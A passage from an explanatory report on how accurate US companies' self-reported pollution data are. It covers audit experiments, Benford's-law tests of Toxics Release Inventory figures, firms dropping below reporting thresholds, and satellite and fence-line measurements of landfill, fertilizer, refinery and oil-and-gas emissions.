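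The agency also sent a random group of companies a letter announcing that it would audit more often. In theory this should have raised p and reduced violations, but 41 percent of the companies that got the letter had violations, compared with 33 percent of the others. The difference could easily be due to chance. After Telle adjusts for the year and the type of company, it falls to 2 percentage points, plus or minus about 12, so the letter may still have had a modest benefit.

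Telle's main explanation is that the agency normally sends a warning first and punishes only companies that ignore it. A company that expects a warning has no reason to comply until an inspector visits, after which it has a strong reason to. That would explain why audits worked and the letter didn't. In the deterrence condition, raising p has no effect if F is zero for a first offense. Some companies may also have ignored the letter or not believed it. The journal version, Telle (2013), reports the same three findings.

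Telle's earlier, non-experimental study, *Effects of inspections on plants' regulatory and environmental performance*, gives a more favorable picture of inspections. Telle found that energy-intensive Norwegian factories committed fewer violations when they were more likely to be inspected, but the effect on their emissions was doubtful.

### What carries over to American reporters

Neither experiment gives an error rate for the GHGRP or TRI. The plants in Gujarat had strong reasons to hide their pollution, since an accurate reading could reveal a violation. In the year before the study, the regulator had cut off utilities to about one in ten of them. A GHGRP reporter usually faces no comparable penalty for reporting truthfully.

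The lesson about auditors probably carries over better, because it concerns who pays them, and most audit markets handle payment the same way. EPA's worry that verifiers would favor their clients was reasonable. But the experiment shows that a regulator can greatly reduce the problem while still using outside auditors, and that certification and rotation rules like Gujarat's aren't enough.

An American version would need some changes. An auditor might need months to understand a refinery, so it would make sense to assign the same auditor for several years, as Duflo and colleagues suggest for complicated financial audits. Large American audit firms may also have more reputation to lose than the small firms in Gujarat, though Duflo and colleagues point out that reputation hasn't reliably kept American financial auditors honest. Re-checking might be easier for the GHGRP, because a gas bill won't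 change between visits the way pollution in a river or chimney can.

Norway's institutions are more like America's, and Telle argues that EPA also tends to warn before it punishes. But the importers had little experience with the rules, whereas most GHGRP reporters have filed for years and get automatic warnings about odd figures. The importers were also answering questions about whether they had broken the law. I expect a smaller gap between self-reports and inspections in the GHGRP, but nobody seems to have repeated either experiment on American reporters.

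Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, compared violations that companies voluntarily disclosed under EPA's Audit Policy with those that EPA found through ordinary enforcement. The disclosed violations were typically minor, and they were more likely to involve reporting and less likely to involve emissions. Companies with good internal audits might simply have fewer serious violations to disclose. But the theory also predicts this pattern if companies disclose violations only when the consequences are small, so a large number of disclosures doesn't prove that the policy is uncovering serious pollution.

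Telle suggests improving self-reports more cheaply by collecting matching information from other companies in the supply chain. If the gas plant's supplier sent EPA a yearly record of its sales to the plant, the chance of catching a false fuel figure would rise from about 1 percent to nearly 100 percent, unless the two companies colluded. A penalty only slightly larger than the gain from misreporting would then be enough to deter it.

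## Statistical tests of the reported numbers

Collecting records from suppliers would require a new rule, but statistical tests need only the figures companies already reported. EPA checks for outliers, which are individual plants that differ from similar ones. Researchers can also test thousands of reports together for signs that many of the figures are wrong, even if no single figure stands out.

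### Benford's law

In many sets of data, more numbers start with 1 than with any other digit. Benford's law gives the share that should start with each digit d:

P(d) = log10(1 + 1/d)

For the digit 1, this is log10(2), or 30.1 percent. The shares then fall steadily:

| First digit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected share (%) | 30.1 | 17.6 | 12.5 | 9.7 | 7.9 | 6.7 | 5.8 | 5.1 | 4.6 |

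The reason is easiest to see with something that grows at a steady rate. Suppose a plant releases 100 pounds of a chemical, and the amount rises by 10 percent a year. The figure starts with 1 for more than seven years, until it reaches 200 pounds. It starts with 9 for only about one year, between 900 and 1,000 pounds, and then starts with 1 again for another seven years.

Benford's law works best for numbers that spread over several powers of ten and result from multiplying different quantities together, such as production, concentration and hours of operation. It doesn't work for numbers confined to a narrow range. Nearly all adults' heights in centimeters start with 1, for example, so they don't fit the law even when they are reported accurately.

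TRI figures seem suitable for a first-digit test, because one plant may release a few pounds and another many millions. GHGRP totals are less suitable because most reporters emit more than 25,000 tonnes. A plant just above that threshold can't have a total starting with 1 unless its emissions grow to 100,000 tonnes, so honest reports would probably contain too few leading 1s.

Researchers also need to know whether a gap between the actual and expected shares is larger than chance would produce. A common measure is the z-statistic:

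z = (|AP − EP| − 1/(2N)) / √(EP(1 − EP)/N)

AP is the actual proportion of numbers that start with a given digit, EP is the expected proportion, and N is how many numbers there are. If 27 percent of the numbers start with 1 instead of the expected 30.1 percent, z is about 0.6 in a set of 100, which could easily be chance, but about 5.9 in a set of 7,684, which is almost certainly not chance. A researcher who tests all nine digits would usually want a z above about 2.8 before calling a gap significant.

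### Honest figures that fail and false figures that pass

Long, Stretesky and colleagues (2023), in *Validity and Self-Reported Data*, suggest using Benford's law to assess self-reported data that nobody would otherwise check for accuracy. A digit test can't distinguish fraud from honest mistakes, so a failed test is only a reason to look at the underlying records.

A set of figures can also fail a first-digit test when every company has followed the rules. TRI lets facilities report many small releases as a range, and EPA's database replaces each range with a number near its middle (5, 250 or 750 pounds). If many facilities use ranges, the data will contain too many figures that start with 5, 2 or 7. Rounding also distorts the first digits of very small releases, because 0.7 pounds becomes 1 pound.

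Standard emission factors can also cause clusters. If 300 metal shops of similar size use the same factor, most might report between 40 and 60 pounds. The numbers 4 and 5 would then be far too common as first digits, even if the factor were exactly right.

Badly wrong figures can also pass a digit test. If the true figures follow Benford's law, multiplying them all by the same number, as when converting pounds to kilograms, won't change that. So if a standard leak factor is half what it should be, every company that uses it will report half its true emissions, and a digit test can't detect the error. Biased methods of this kind have caused trouble in oil and gas.

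The test is also poor at detecting small lies. A manager who takes 4 percent off an honest figure usually leaves the first digit unchanged. The test is better at detecting invented figures, because people who make up numbers tend to use high digits too often, but there have to be many such figures. Suppose some of the 7,684 figures in the earlier example were invented and equally likely to start with any digit, while the rest followed Benford's law. About 600 figures, or nearly 8 percent, would have to be invented before the shortage of 1s would typically become statistically significant.

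### Lead and nitric acid

De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, used the concentrations that EPA's monitors had measured in the air to check whether a Benford pattern was reasonable to expect for a particular chemical. If the first digits of those measurements became steadily less common from 1 to 9, De Marchi and Hamilton expected a similar pattern in the air emissions that plants reported to TRI.

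The reported figures for lead and nitric acid didn't show the expected statistical pattern. De Marchi and Hamilton concluded that plants weren't reporting accurate estimates of their air emissions of these two heavily regulated chemicals.

Plants had reported large drops in their air emissions, but the monitors didn't always show similar drops in concentration. This is worrying because the fall in reported releases is the usual evidence that TRI has reduced pollution.

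A mismatch between reported emissions and monitor readings doesn't prove that the reports were false, because a monitor measures a chemical from every source. Suppose TRI plants emit 40 percent of a chemical in the air around a monitor, and the rest comes from traffic and small businesses. If the plants cut their emissions in half, the concentration will fall by only 20 percent, even if their reports are accurate. Changes in the wind can hide or exaggerate the drop.

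Nitric acid is a particularly difficult case because much of the nitric acid in the air forms there, from nitrogen oxides that vehicles and power plants emit. The monitors therefore partly measure nitric acid that nobody should have reported to TRI, and the digits of those measurements may be a poor guide to the digits of honest reports. The finding for lead is less open to this objection, since lead doesn't form in the air.

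### Did lead reporting improve after 2001?

A rule change allowed researchers to test the reported lead numbers again. EPA's *Lead and Lead Compounds; Lowering of Reporting Thresholds* (2001) cut the threshold for reporting most kinds of lead to 100 pounds a year, starting with reporting year 2001.

Zahran, Iverson and colleagues (2014), in *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved*, treated this rule change as a natural experiment. They used Benford's law to test the lead emissions and off-site transfers that facilities reported before and after it, and found that the change had made the data significantly more accurate.

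This was surprising because the rule required more of companies while the chance of an audit and the expected penalty for misreporting had apparently fallen, so under the deterrence condition reports should have become less honest. Zahran and colleagues suggest that the rule's specific requirements made companies invest in how they handled reporting, and that the public had become more aware of the dangers of lead. This would fit Brehm and Hamilton's finding that ignorance explained missing reports better than evasion did. A company that has to set up a proper system to track its lead will make fewer mistakes, whether or not it fears an inspector.

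But the rule also changed the numbers in ways that could have improved the fit with Benford's law even if no facility had estimated its lead releases more carefully. EPA stopped facilities from reporting lead releases as ranges, which removed the artificial 5s, 250s and 750s. It also told them to report fractions of a pound if their data were good enough, so a release of 0.7 pounds no longer had to be rounded to 1 pound.

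The number of facilities reporting lead also rose, from 1,997 for 2000 to 8,444 for 2001. Many of the new facilities presumably handled much less lead than the old ones, so the reported figures would have spread over more powers of ten, as Benford's law requires.

A researcher could separate these explanations by repeating the test with two adjustments. Including only facilities that reported both before and after the change would remove the effect of the newcomers, and converting the later figures back into ranges would remove the effect of the ranges. If the improvement remained after both adjustments, it would be much stronger evidence that companies had become more careful.

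### Why the totals can look normal

Osiecki, Hussaini and colleagues (2024), in *Validating self-reported Toxic Release Inventory data using Benford's Law*, reached a more reassuring conclusion about TRI as a whole. They wanted to know whether emergency planners could rely on the data when a flood threatened a chemical plant. They tested the first digit, the second digit, and the first two digits together of total releases at 7,684 sites in places with a history of flood disasters. Each site's total ranged from 1 pound to nearly 886 million pounds.

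The totals fitted Benford's law well. On average, the share of sites with each first digit differed from the law's prediction by about 0.35 percentage points, only slightly more than the 0.27 points or so that chance alone would produce in a sample this large. The paper misstates some of its test cutoffs, and at one point it treats large z-statistics as a sign of a good fit when they indicate a poor one. But its average differences are within the limits that researchers normally use.

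Osiecki and colleagues conclude that the data show no widespread errors or manipulation, although they add that this doesn't confirm any individual figure. Even the general conclusion is too strong, because the test could have missed several hundred sites inventing their totals, or every site understating its releases by the same percentage.

This result doesn't contradict the earlier finding about lead, because a total across chemicals can hide a problem with one of them. Suppose a plant reports 40,000 pounds of toluene and 90 pounds of lead, for a total of 40,090 pounds. If the true amount of lead were 900 pounds, the total would be 40,900. Both totals start with 4. The plant could report any amount of lead below 10,000 pounds without changing the first digit, which is the one the test examines.

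The studies also cover different periods. De Marchi and Hamilton published when companies had filed only a few years of reports under the new lead rule, while Osiecki and colleagues downloaded their data in 2021. All three findings could be correct if lead reports were poor in the 1990s and improved after 2001, and if the totals for whole plants look normal today.

Sample size is a less convincing explanation. A test on a single chemical usually has fewer figures than a test on every plant's total, which makes a given departure harder to detect, so lead should have been more likely to pass. However, researchers who combine several years of reports can overstate how much evidence they have. A plant that releases about 900 pounds every year for ten years adds ten 9s to the data, but they are closer to one piece of evidence than ten.

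The question about nitric acid remains unresolved because Zahran and colleagues studied only lead, and the totals that Osiecki and colleagues used show very little about any one chemical.

### Plants that drop below a reporting threshold

Reported pollution can also fall because companies lawfully stop reporting. Suppose a factory uses 10,400 pounds of a cleaning solvent and releases 3,000 pounds of it. The next year it uses 9,900 pounds, just under the TRI threshold, and files no report. If its releases fell in proportion to its use, they dropped by less than 150 pounds, but the TRI total drops by 3,000.

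Bennear estimated the size of this effect in Massachusetts in *What do we really know?* (2008). A longer version appeared under her earlier name, Lori Snyder, in EPA's workshop proceedings, *Corporate Environmental Behavior and the Effectiveness of Government Interventions* (2004). Massachusetts was a good place to study the effect because companies there must report how much of each chemical they use, as well as how much they release. The state's form also includes an optional question about why a company stopped reporting a chemical.

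Between 1990 and 1999, facilities reported a chemical one year but not the next in 3,758 cases. About a third of the facilities gave a reason, and two-thirds of those said they still used the chemical but had dropped below the threshold. Only about one in five said they hadn't used the chemical that year, had replaced it, or had eliminated it.

Bennear then used the answers from facilities that responded to predict why the other facilities' reports had disappeared. A facility whose use of the chemical had been close to the threshold the year before was more likely to have dropped below it. In all, she estimated that about 70 percent of the reports that disappeared were from facilities still using the chemical.

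Nobody knows how much these facilities released after they stopped reporting, so Bennear tried three assumptions. The table covers only industries and chemicals that were subject to the Massachusetts rules throughout the period. Total releases include waste that facilities sent elsewhere for disposal or recycling.

| What facilities released after dropping below the threshold | Fall in on-site releases, 1990–1999 | Fall in total releases, 1991–1999 |
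|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.7% | 53.9% |
| An amount that kept falling at the average rate | 68.2% | 36.4% |
| The same amount as in their last report, every year | 43.1% | 30.9% |

People who add up TRI reports make the first assumption, usually without realizing it. Under the second, missing reports account for about 10 percent of the fall in on-site releases and about a third of the fall in total releases. Under the third, they account for about 40 percent of the apparent improvement in both columns. This is the largest plausible effect, because a company that uses less of a chemical will usually release less of it too.

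However, the third assumption is less extreme than it looks. In 287 cases, a facility dropped below the threshold and later resumed reporting the chemical. These facilities then reported an average of 796 pounds more than before they stopped. They may not be typical, since they had increased their use enough to cross the threshold again.

The result also depends on the predictions for facilities that didn't answer the question. If Bennear counted only facilities that said they had dropped below the threshold, missing reports could explain at most 15 percent of the fall in total releases and 17 percent of the fall in on-site releases.

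Even in the worst case, on-site releases in Massachusetts fell by 43 percent over the decade, but comparisons between facilities are less reliable. Bennear sorted facilities into four equal groups by releases and found that up to 45 percent could be in the wrong group. Among the facilities that appeared cleanest, the figure was as high as 66 percent, compared with 24 percent among those that appeared dirtiest. A list of the worst polluters is therefore more trustworthy than a list of the cleanest facilities, because a facility that drops out of the data can look clean.

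These percentages don't apply to the whole country. Massachusetts facilities reported average releases of about 23,000 pounds, compared with about 166,000 elsewhere, so more of them were probably close to a threshold. The state also pressed companies to use fewer toxic chemicals. But the federal thresholds are higher for many uses, which leaves more pollution unreported. When EPA lowered the threshold for lead, reported releases rose by 69 million pounds, or about 19 percent, and roughly half of the increase came from facilities that hadn't reported lead the year before.

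Researchers can reduce the problem by counting how many chemicals each facility reports. If a new policy lowers releases but not the number of chemicals reported, the improvement is probably real. Bennear also recommended adding the Massachusetts question to the federal form. At the 2004 workshop, John Dombrowski, an official in EPA's TRI program, praised the research but said of this idea and of lower thresholds, "that's not going to happen". EPA was then considering raising the thresholds to reduce paperwork.

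### The 25,000-tonne threshold for greenhouse gases

Because the main GHGRP threshold depends on emissions, a plant slightly above 25,000 tonnes could avoid reporting by choosing a calculation method that gives a lower figure. For example, a plant that gets 25,400 tonnes by measuring the heat content of its gas would get about 24,800 by using the default value from the earlier natural gas example. Avoiding the cost of reporting could make this worthwhile, although a small gas-burning plant probably spends much less on reporting than the average reporter does.

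False declines should be a smaller problem in the GHGRP than in TRI, because a facility normally has to keep reporting until its emissions have stayed below 25,000 tonnes for five years in a row, or below 15,000 for three. A plant that goes from 25,400 tonnes to 24,800 will therefore show a drop of 600 tonnes in the data, not 25,400. This rule doesn't help with plants that have always calculated their emissions as just under the 25,000-tonne threshold, since they may never have filed a report.

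If many plants were choosing their calculations to stay below the 25,000-tonne reporting threshold, there would be unusually many plants just below it and unusually few just above, a pattern economists call bunching. The published data leave out most plants below the threshold, but a researcher could still look for a shortage above it. Smaller plants generally outnumber larger ones, so finding fewer plants between 25,000 and 26,000 tonnes than between 26,000 and 27,000 would be suspicious.

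State data could fill in part of the missing range. California, for example, collects reports from facilities that emit as little as 10,000 tonnes. But its carbon market also generally starts at 25,000 tonnes, so plants clustered just below that level might be avoiding the carbon price rather than EPA's paperwork.

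## Reported emissions compared with outside measurement

Digit tests and threshold counts use only the figures companies reported. Scientists can also measure the pollution itself and compare it with the reports, which can reveal an error common to a whole industry. Most of this work concerns methane, because it escapes from many places where companies have no instruments and because aircraft and satellites can detect it.

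### From a gas plume to an annual figure

Methane absorbs certain wavelengths of infrared light. An instrument overhead measures how much of that light is missing from sunlight reflected off the ground, and scientists use this to calculate how much methane the light passed through. They then subtract the background level, the methane that would be in the air anyway.

To turn this amount into a rate, they need the wind speed:

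emission rate = wind speed × extra methane per meter of plume

Suppose a slice across the plume, one meter thick, contains 0.2 kilograms of extra methane, and the wind blows at 5 meters a second. Five slices pass every second, together carrying one kilogram of methane. The emission rate is therefore 3.6 tonnes an hour, or about 31,500 tonnes a year if it continued all year. If the wind was actually 4 meters a second, the estimate is 25 percent too high.

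Balasus, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Satellite monitoring of annual US landfill methane emissions and trends*, used this method with TROPOMI, an instrument on a European satellite that scans the whole world every day. One TROPOMI pixel covers at least 5.5 by 7 kilometers, much bigger than a landfill. To get a sharper picture, Balasus and colleagues rotated the images from the 95 to 129 days a year with good data so that the wind always blew the same way, then averaged them.

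Instruments on aircraft produce finer images, detailed enough to locate a single broken vent, but an aircraft may pass over a site only a few times. A facility's report covers the whole year, so it will look too low if a flight coincides with a brief leak, or too high if the flight falls on a quiet day.

Estimates for the Sampson County landfill in North Carolina, which Balasus and colleagues collected, show how much the method matters:

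| Method | Observations | Methane (tonnes a year) |
|---|---|---|
| GHGSat, a group of commercial satellites | 9 | 7,000 ± 4,000 |
| TROPOMI, yearly averages | About 100 days a year | 30,000 ± 3,000 |
| Aircraft | 1 | 41,000 ± 17,000 |
| TROPOMI, individual plumes | 3 | 47,000 ± 9,000 |

The last figure is probably too high, because this method works only on days when the plume is strong enough to stand out. The first figure is probably too low, because GHGSat detects concentrated plumes and can miss gas seeping from a wide area.

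Scientists also have to decide which site the gas came from. Nesser, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *High-resolution US methane emissions inferred from an inversion of 2019 TROPOMI satellite*, started with a map of estimated emissions, calculated what TROPOMI should have measured if the map was right, and then adjusted the map to fit the actual measurements. Their results therefore depend partly on the starting map. Its landfill figures came from 2012, a year before the Puente Hills landfill in California closed, so they may have attributed methane from nearby oil and gas operations to the landfill.

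### Facility reports and the national inventory

Two sets of EPA figures are easy to confuse. The GHGRP collects reports from individual facilities. EPA's national greenhouse gas inventory, which the United States submits to the United Nations, estimates emissions for the whole country, including sources too small to report. Measured emissions can therefore be 50 percent above the inventory without being 50 percent above what the average facility reported.

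The link between GHGRP reports and EPA's emissions inventory varies by industry. For municipal landfills, EPA adds up the reports and adds 11 percent for landfills that don't report, so errors in the reports carry over into the inventory. For oil and gas, EPA mainly scales up measurements of activities and equipment, such as valves and seals, according to *Closing the methane gap in US oil and natural gas production emissions*.

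The same measurement can therefore agree with one set of figures but not the other. An earlier study that Nesser and colleagues cite found that emissions in the Barnett Shale, a gas field in Texas, were consistent with the field's share of the national inventory but higher than most facilities there had reported to the GHGRP.

### Landfill methane

Buried garbage gives off methane as it rots. Landfills are a good test of the reporting system because they almost never measure the total they emit and have to calculate it.

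For *Quantifying methane emissions from United States landfills* (2024), Cusworth, Duren and colleagues surveyed 250 landfills in 18 states from the air between 2018 and 2022, usually at least three times each. They found strong plumes at 52 percent of the sites. As a check, a second aircraft with a different instrument flew low spirals around some of the landfills, and in 15 comparisons the two methods agreed fairly well.

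The newest study, *Global satellite survey reveals uncertainty in landfill methane emissions* (Dogniaux, Maasakkers and colleagues, 2025), used GHGSat satellites to observe 151 waste sites around the world. It could compare satellite estimates for 37 landfills with the emissions reported to national programs in the United States, Canada and Europe.

All of these comparisons are with facility reports:

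| Study | Landfills compared | Measured emissions relative to reported emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Cusworth and colleagues | US landfills surveyed by aircraft | 2.7 times on average, but 1.4 times at the 20 sites with at least ten flights |
| Nesser and colleagues | 70 large US landfills | 1.8 times at the median |
| Balasus and colleagues | 4 large landfills in the Southeast | 6 times on average |
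| Dogniaux and colleagues | 37 landfills in several countries | No clear overall bias, but at least 2 times at 14 sites |

The drop from 2.7 to 1.4 suggests that sparse sampling exaggerated the average gap, although the 20 sites with the most flights may also differ from the rest. Carbon Mapper, the nonprofit whose scientists led the study, uses the lower figure in its summary.

The six-to-one ratio is evidence about four landfills and shouldn't be applied to the other thousand or so. Balasus and colleagues chose sites far from other methane sources and easy to observe all year. Nesser and colleagues used a broader sample, though it leaves out small landfills and those too close to other large sources. They also estimated that all US landfills together emitted 6.9 million tonnes in 2019, 51 percent more than the 4.6 million in the national inventory.

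A landfill's reported emissions give almost no indication of its measured emissions, which is a bigger problem that the averages hide. Nesser and colleagues found no correlation between the two, and neither did Dogniaux and colleagues. Cusworth and colleagues found almost none, even at the sites with at least ten flights. A list of the worst landfills based on GHGRP reports would therefore be a poor guide to which ones to fix first.

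Some reports are also too high. In the aircraft survey, 53 percent of landfills had measured emissions below the reported figure or no strong plume. Nesser and colleagues found five landfills that emitted much less than they had reported for 2019. Three of them changed their calculation methods the next year and reported far lower figures, close to the satellite estimates. This is some evidence that the satellite estimates were right.

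### Two equations for the same landfill

Many landfills drill wells to collect their gas, which they then burn or sell. The GHGRP makes them calculate their emissions in two ways, and both start from the same equation:

E = (G − R) × (1 − OX) + ID

Here, E is the methane emitted, G is the methane the waste generates, and R is the methane the wells recover. OX is the fraction of the escaping gas that breaks down in the soil. ID covers recovered gas that isn't fully destroyed, for example because a flare burns badly.

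The two methods differ only in how they estimate G. In the generation-first method, the landfill uses a formula for how fast its buried waste decays. In the recovery-first method, it divides the gas it recovered by the share of the total it assumes its wells caught, which averaged 72 percent in 2022.

Suppose a landfill recovers 10,000 tonnes of methane and destroys all of it, and a tenth of the remaining methane breaks down in the soil. If the decay formula gives 24,000 tonnes generated, estimated emissions are (24,000 − 10,000) × 0.9, or 12,600 tonnes. Under the recovery-first method, estimated generation is 10,000 ÷ 0.72, or about 13,900 tonnes, and estimated emissions are 3,500 tonnes.

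If half the wells flood and the landfill recovers only 5,000 tonnes, the generation-first figure rises to 17,100 tonnes. But if the landfill still assumes that it catches 72 percent of the gas, its recovery-first figure falls by half, to 1,750 tonnes, even though more gas is escaping.

The rule lets a landfill report whichever result it believes best represents its emissions. All four landfills that Balasus and colleagues studied chose the recovery-first method every year from 2019 through 2022, and their results were about a quarter of what the generation-first method gave. Satellite estimates matched the generation-first results at two of the sites and were higher than the results of both methods at the other two.

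Nationally, 789 landfills could choose between the two methods in 2022, and 570 of them (72 percent) chose the recovery-first method. Requiring all 789 to use the generation-first method would have made total reported landfill emissions almost twice as high as requiring the recovery-first method.

This choice has also distorted the trend. According to the national inventory, landfill emissions fell by 19 percent between 2005 and 2022. Balasus and colleagues found that the reported drop occurred because more and more landfills chose the lower of their two results. Under the generation-first method, emissions were the same in 2022 as in 2005. A flat trend is more plausible, because the amount of waste going into landfills rose by 30 percent between 2010 and 2022 while the amount of methane recovered rose by only 6 percent.

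The accuracy of the generation-first method is less clear. For US landfills, Dogniaux and colleagues found that the recovery-first method gave figures about half as high as their GHGSat measurements, and the generation-first method about 1.5 times as high. Balasus and colleagues argue that GHGSat misses gas that seeps out slowly, which would make the generation-first method look less accurate than it is. Both groups agree that the recovery-first method, which is the more popular one, gives figures that are too low.

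### Fertilizer plants

Ammonia fertilizer plants use natural gas, which is mostly methane, as both fuel and raw material. Zhou, Passow and colleagues (2019), in *Estimation of methane emissions from the U.S. ammonia fertilizer industry*, measured methane downwind of six of these plants in September 2016. They drove a Google Street View car carrying a gas analyzer along public roads near each plant, without telling the operators.

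The car passed through each plant's plume between 24 and 93 times. The researchers began by treating a wide range of emission rates as equally likely and narrowed the range after each pass. At one plant in Iowa, the estimate stabilized after about 20 passes. They ignored narrow methane spikes, which probably came from small pipeline leaks beside the road.

On average, the plants lost about 0.34 percent of the gas they used. If the other plants in the industry lost the same share, the industry emitted about 29,000 tonnes of methane a year, plus or minus 18,000. The plants had reported a total of 200 tonnes to the GHGRP, so the estimate was about 145 times the reported figure.

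That ratio is very uncertain because it depends on measurements of six plants over two and a half weeks and on rough estimates of how much gas each plant used. Under the assumptions most favorable to the industry, its emissions would be about 2,000 tonnes, still ten times what it reported. Zhou and colleagues also compared their estimate with the national inventory, which attributed about 8,000 tonnes of methane to all industrial processes. Their estimate was more than three times that amount, so confusing the two comparisons could produce an error of a factor of about 40.

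The Environmental Defense Fund, which campaigns for lower methane emissions, helped pay for the study, and two of its scientists co-wrote it. But the six plants reported such low emissions that even a large measurement error wouldn't explain the difference.

The plants could have reported these figures without breaking any rule. The fertilizer industry used 383 million mmBtu of gas in 2014. If it had burned all of it, the GHGRP's default of one gram of methane per mmBtu would have given 383 tonnes of methane. But it used much of the gas as a raw material, so the formula should produce roughly 200 tonnes. The plants probably applied the formula correctly, but it covers only methane left over from burning fuel, not gas that leaks elsewhere in the plant.

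### Benzene at the refinery fence

Toxic releases are harder to check from outside because most toxic chemicals don't show up in satellite data the way methane does. De Marchi and Hamilton had to rely on public air monitors, but monitors at a factory's fence provide a closer check.

Since 2018 EPA has required oil refineries to measure benzene, which causes leukemia, along their fence lines. A refinery has to find and fix the source if its own contribution averages more than 9 micrograms per cubic meter over a year. Researchers need a computer model of the wind to relate the concentrations that the monitors measure to the tons of benzene that a refinery reports.

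Andrew Gray and Ranajit Sahu, two experts in air pollution modeling, used 2019 data to check the reported emissions of three refineries. They entered the reported emissions into a model that EPA uses, calculated the expected benzene concentration at each refinery's fence, and compared it with the monitor readings. After they subtracted benzene from other sources, the measured concentrations were 7 times the predicted level at Houston Refining, 28 times at the Pasadena refinery near Houston, and 27 times at the Navajo refinery in New Mexico.

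The Environmental Integrity Project, an advocacy group, worked with Gray and Sahu on the analysis. It had also joined the lawsuit that led EPA to require the monitors. These ratios come from the group's own news site, Oil & Gas Watch, and deserve more caution than results reviewed by independent scientists. The study covered only three refineries, so it can't provide an industry average.

The refineries' figures came from their annual emissions reports to state governments and EPA, not from TRI. Those reports feed into a separate database called the National Emissions Inventory. A refinery may use the same benzene estimate for TRI, but the study didn't check this.

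A concentration 27 times too high also doesn't necessarily mean that a refinery emitted 27 times as much benzene as it reported, because a leak beside a monitor raises the reading much more than the same leak in the middle of the site. Part of the gap at the Navajo refinery came from one leaking tank, which released over eight tons of benzene between late March and May. That was more than three times what the refinery reported for the year.

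In this case, the monitors showed that the estimate was wrong. The refinery also had to look for the cause of the high readings, and it took the tank out of service. The annual report would have come too late to help people living nearby.

### Oil and gas

The best-known methane figures for oil and gas are comparisons with EPA's national inventory. *Methane emissions from US low production oil and natural gas well sites* reports that Alvarez and colleagues combined earlier field studies and estimated that the industry emitted 13 million tonnes in 2015, 60 percent more than EPA's estimate. EPA later lowered its estimate for that year, which increased the gap to 70 percent.

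*Observation-derived 2010-2019 trends in methane emissions and intensities* estimates that methane emissions averaged 14.8 million tonnes a year from 2010 through 2019, 70 percent above EPA's figure. Nesser and colleagues estimated only 10.4 million tonnes for 2019, 12 percent above EPA's inventory, while another group estimated 15.6 million for the same year. Nesser and colleagues attribute part of this difference to the groups' assumptions about the size of the errors in their starting maps.

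The inventory is therefore probably too low, but it's unclear whether the gap is closer to 10 percent or 70 percent. These ratios also don't measure the accuracy of any company's GHGRP report, because the inventory covers many small sites that don't report and EPA builds it differently.

### Why reports and measurements disagree

One cause of the discrepancy is an outdated or biased factor. Nesser and colleagues compared the methane that 38 landfills recovered with their measured emissions, and calculated that the wells caught about 50 percent of the methane on average. The landfills' reports implied 61 percent, and EPA's default was 75 percent. Even if a landfill measures its recovered methane perfectly at 10,000 tonnes, assuming a rate of 61 percent when the true rate is 50 percent would put the methane that escapes the wells at about 6,400 tonnes instead of 10,000.

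A formula can also leave out rare, very large leaks. Zavala-Araiza, Alvarez and colleagues (2017), in *Super-emitters in natural gas infrastructure are caused by abnormal process conditions*, simulated the emissions from every component at gas production sites in the Barnett Shale. The total was two-thirds of what other researchers had measured at whole sites. Routine operations that release a lot of gas on purpose would have to happen more than ten times as often to explain how frequently researchers found high emissions. Zavala-Araiza and colleagues concluded that malfunctions and other abnormal conditions caused the rest of the emissions.

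A malfunction makes a report wrong only if the formula assumes that the equipment works. Cusworth and colleagues found a methane plume from what seemed to be an unlit flare or vent at a landfill in the South. They saw it on every flight between May 2021 and June 2022, and fire-detecting satellites detected no sign that the flare was lit between flights. At the average rate they measured, the source would have released 12,900 tonnes of methane in a year, equal to 11 percent of what all the landfills in that state reported.

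Landfill operators can easily miss such problems. Most have to check for leaks only four times a year, by walking across the site with a gas detector. Inspectors often avoid the area where trucks are dumping fresh waste, because it is dangerous. But Dogniaux and colleagues found that the plumes tend to come from this area. At 18 of the 21 sites with the most data, the plumes started significantly closer to recent surface activity than expected by chance.

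Some landfills with large gaps between reported and measured emissions also had known violations. Newby Island in California received 30 violation notices between 2014 and 2020, including some for shutting down its gas collection system. A landfill in Sussex County, Virginia, paid a $99,000 fine in 2016 for failing to deal with cracks in its cover. These records help explain why the sites might have leaked, but they don't show that anyone lied about the emissions.

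Deceit is the hardest cause to establish from the air, because the plume from the unlit flare would look the same whether the operator hadn't noticed the problem or chose not to report it. To prove a lie, EPA would need evidence of what people at the company knew, such as maintenance logs or emails.

The landfill managers' choice of the equation with the lower result is more suspicious, because they had both results. Still, the rule depends on what they believe, and a manager could sincerely think that the decay formula exaggerates emissions, as Dogniaux and colleagues found it often does. At the fertilizer plants, the shared formula is a much simpler explanation than six separate decisions to lie.

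These studies therefore can't provide a rate of dishonest reporting, but they show that reports can be badly wrong even if nearly everyone is honest.

### EPA's new formulas and their uncertain future

EPA changed both the landfill rules and the oil and gas rules in 2024. In April it lowered the share of gas that landfills can assume they collect and raised the decay rates in the generation-first method. It also encouraged landfills to account for broken equipment for collecting and burning gas. If the landfill in the earlier example had to assume it collected 62 percent of its gas instead of 72 percent, its recovery-first figure would rise from 3,500 tonnes to about 5,500. Balasus and colleagues expect a large gap between the two methods to remain, and landfills can still choose between them.

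EPA issued its May 2024 oil and gas rule in response to Congress's demand for reports based on empirical data. The rule gives companies more ways to use their own measurements instead of standard factors. It also adds a category for large releases that the other formulas miss, generally those of at least 100 kilograms of methane an hour. A leak at that rate that lasted all year would release 876 tonnes of methane, equivalent to about 24,500 tonnes of carbon dioxide, which is almost enough by itself to require a facility to report to the GHGRP. EPA has also asked for information on using advanced technologies to measure methane for the program.

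The industry worried about how the new figures would look. At a private trade meeting in 2023, an energy analyst called the planned changes a "major PR headache", according to Santarsiero and Braun's *Inside the struggle to dismantle America’s greenhouse gas data* (2026). In 2025, a consultant predicted that some companies' reported methane would rise to four to ten times its earlier level. Another consultant told a gas industry conference in spring 2026 to expect an increase of about 16 percent. EQT, a large gas producer, has cited the new rule as one reason its reported emissions rose in 2025.

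Companies fairly complain that a new formula can make reported emissions jump when the amount of gas escaping hasn't changed. But this is a weak reason to keep an inaccurate formula, because EPA could publish figures under both methods for a few years.

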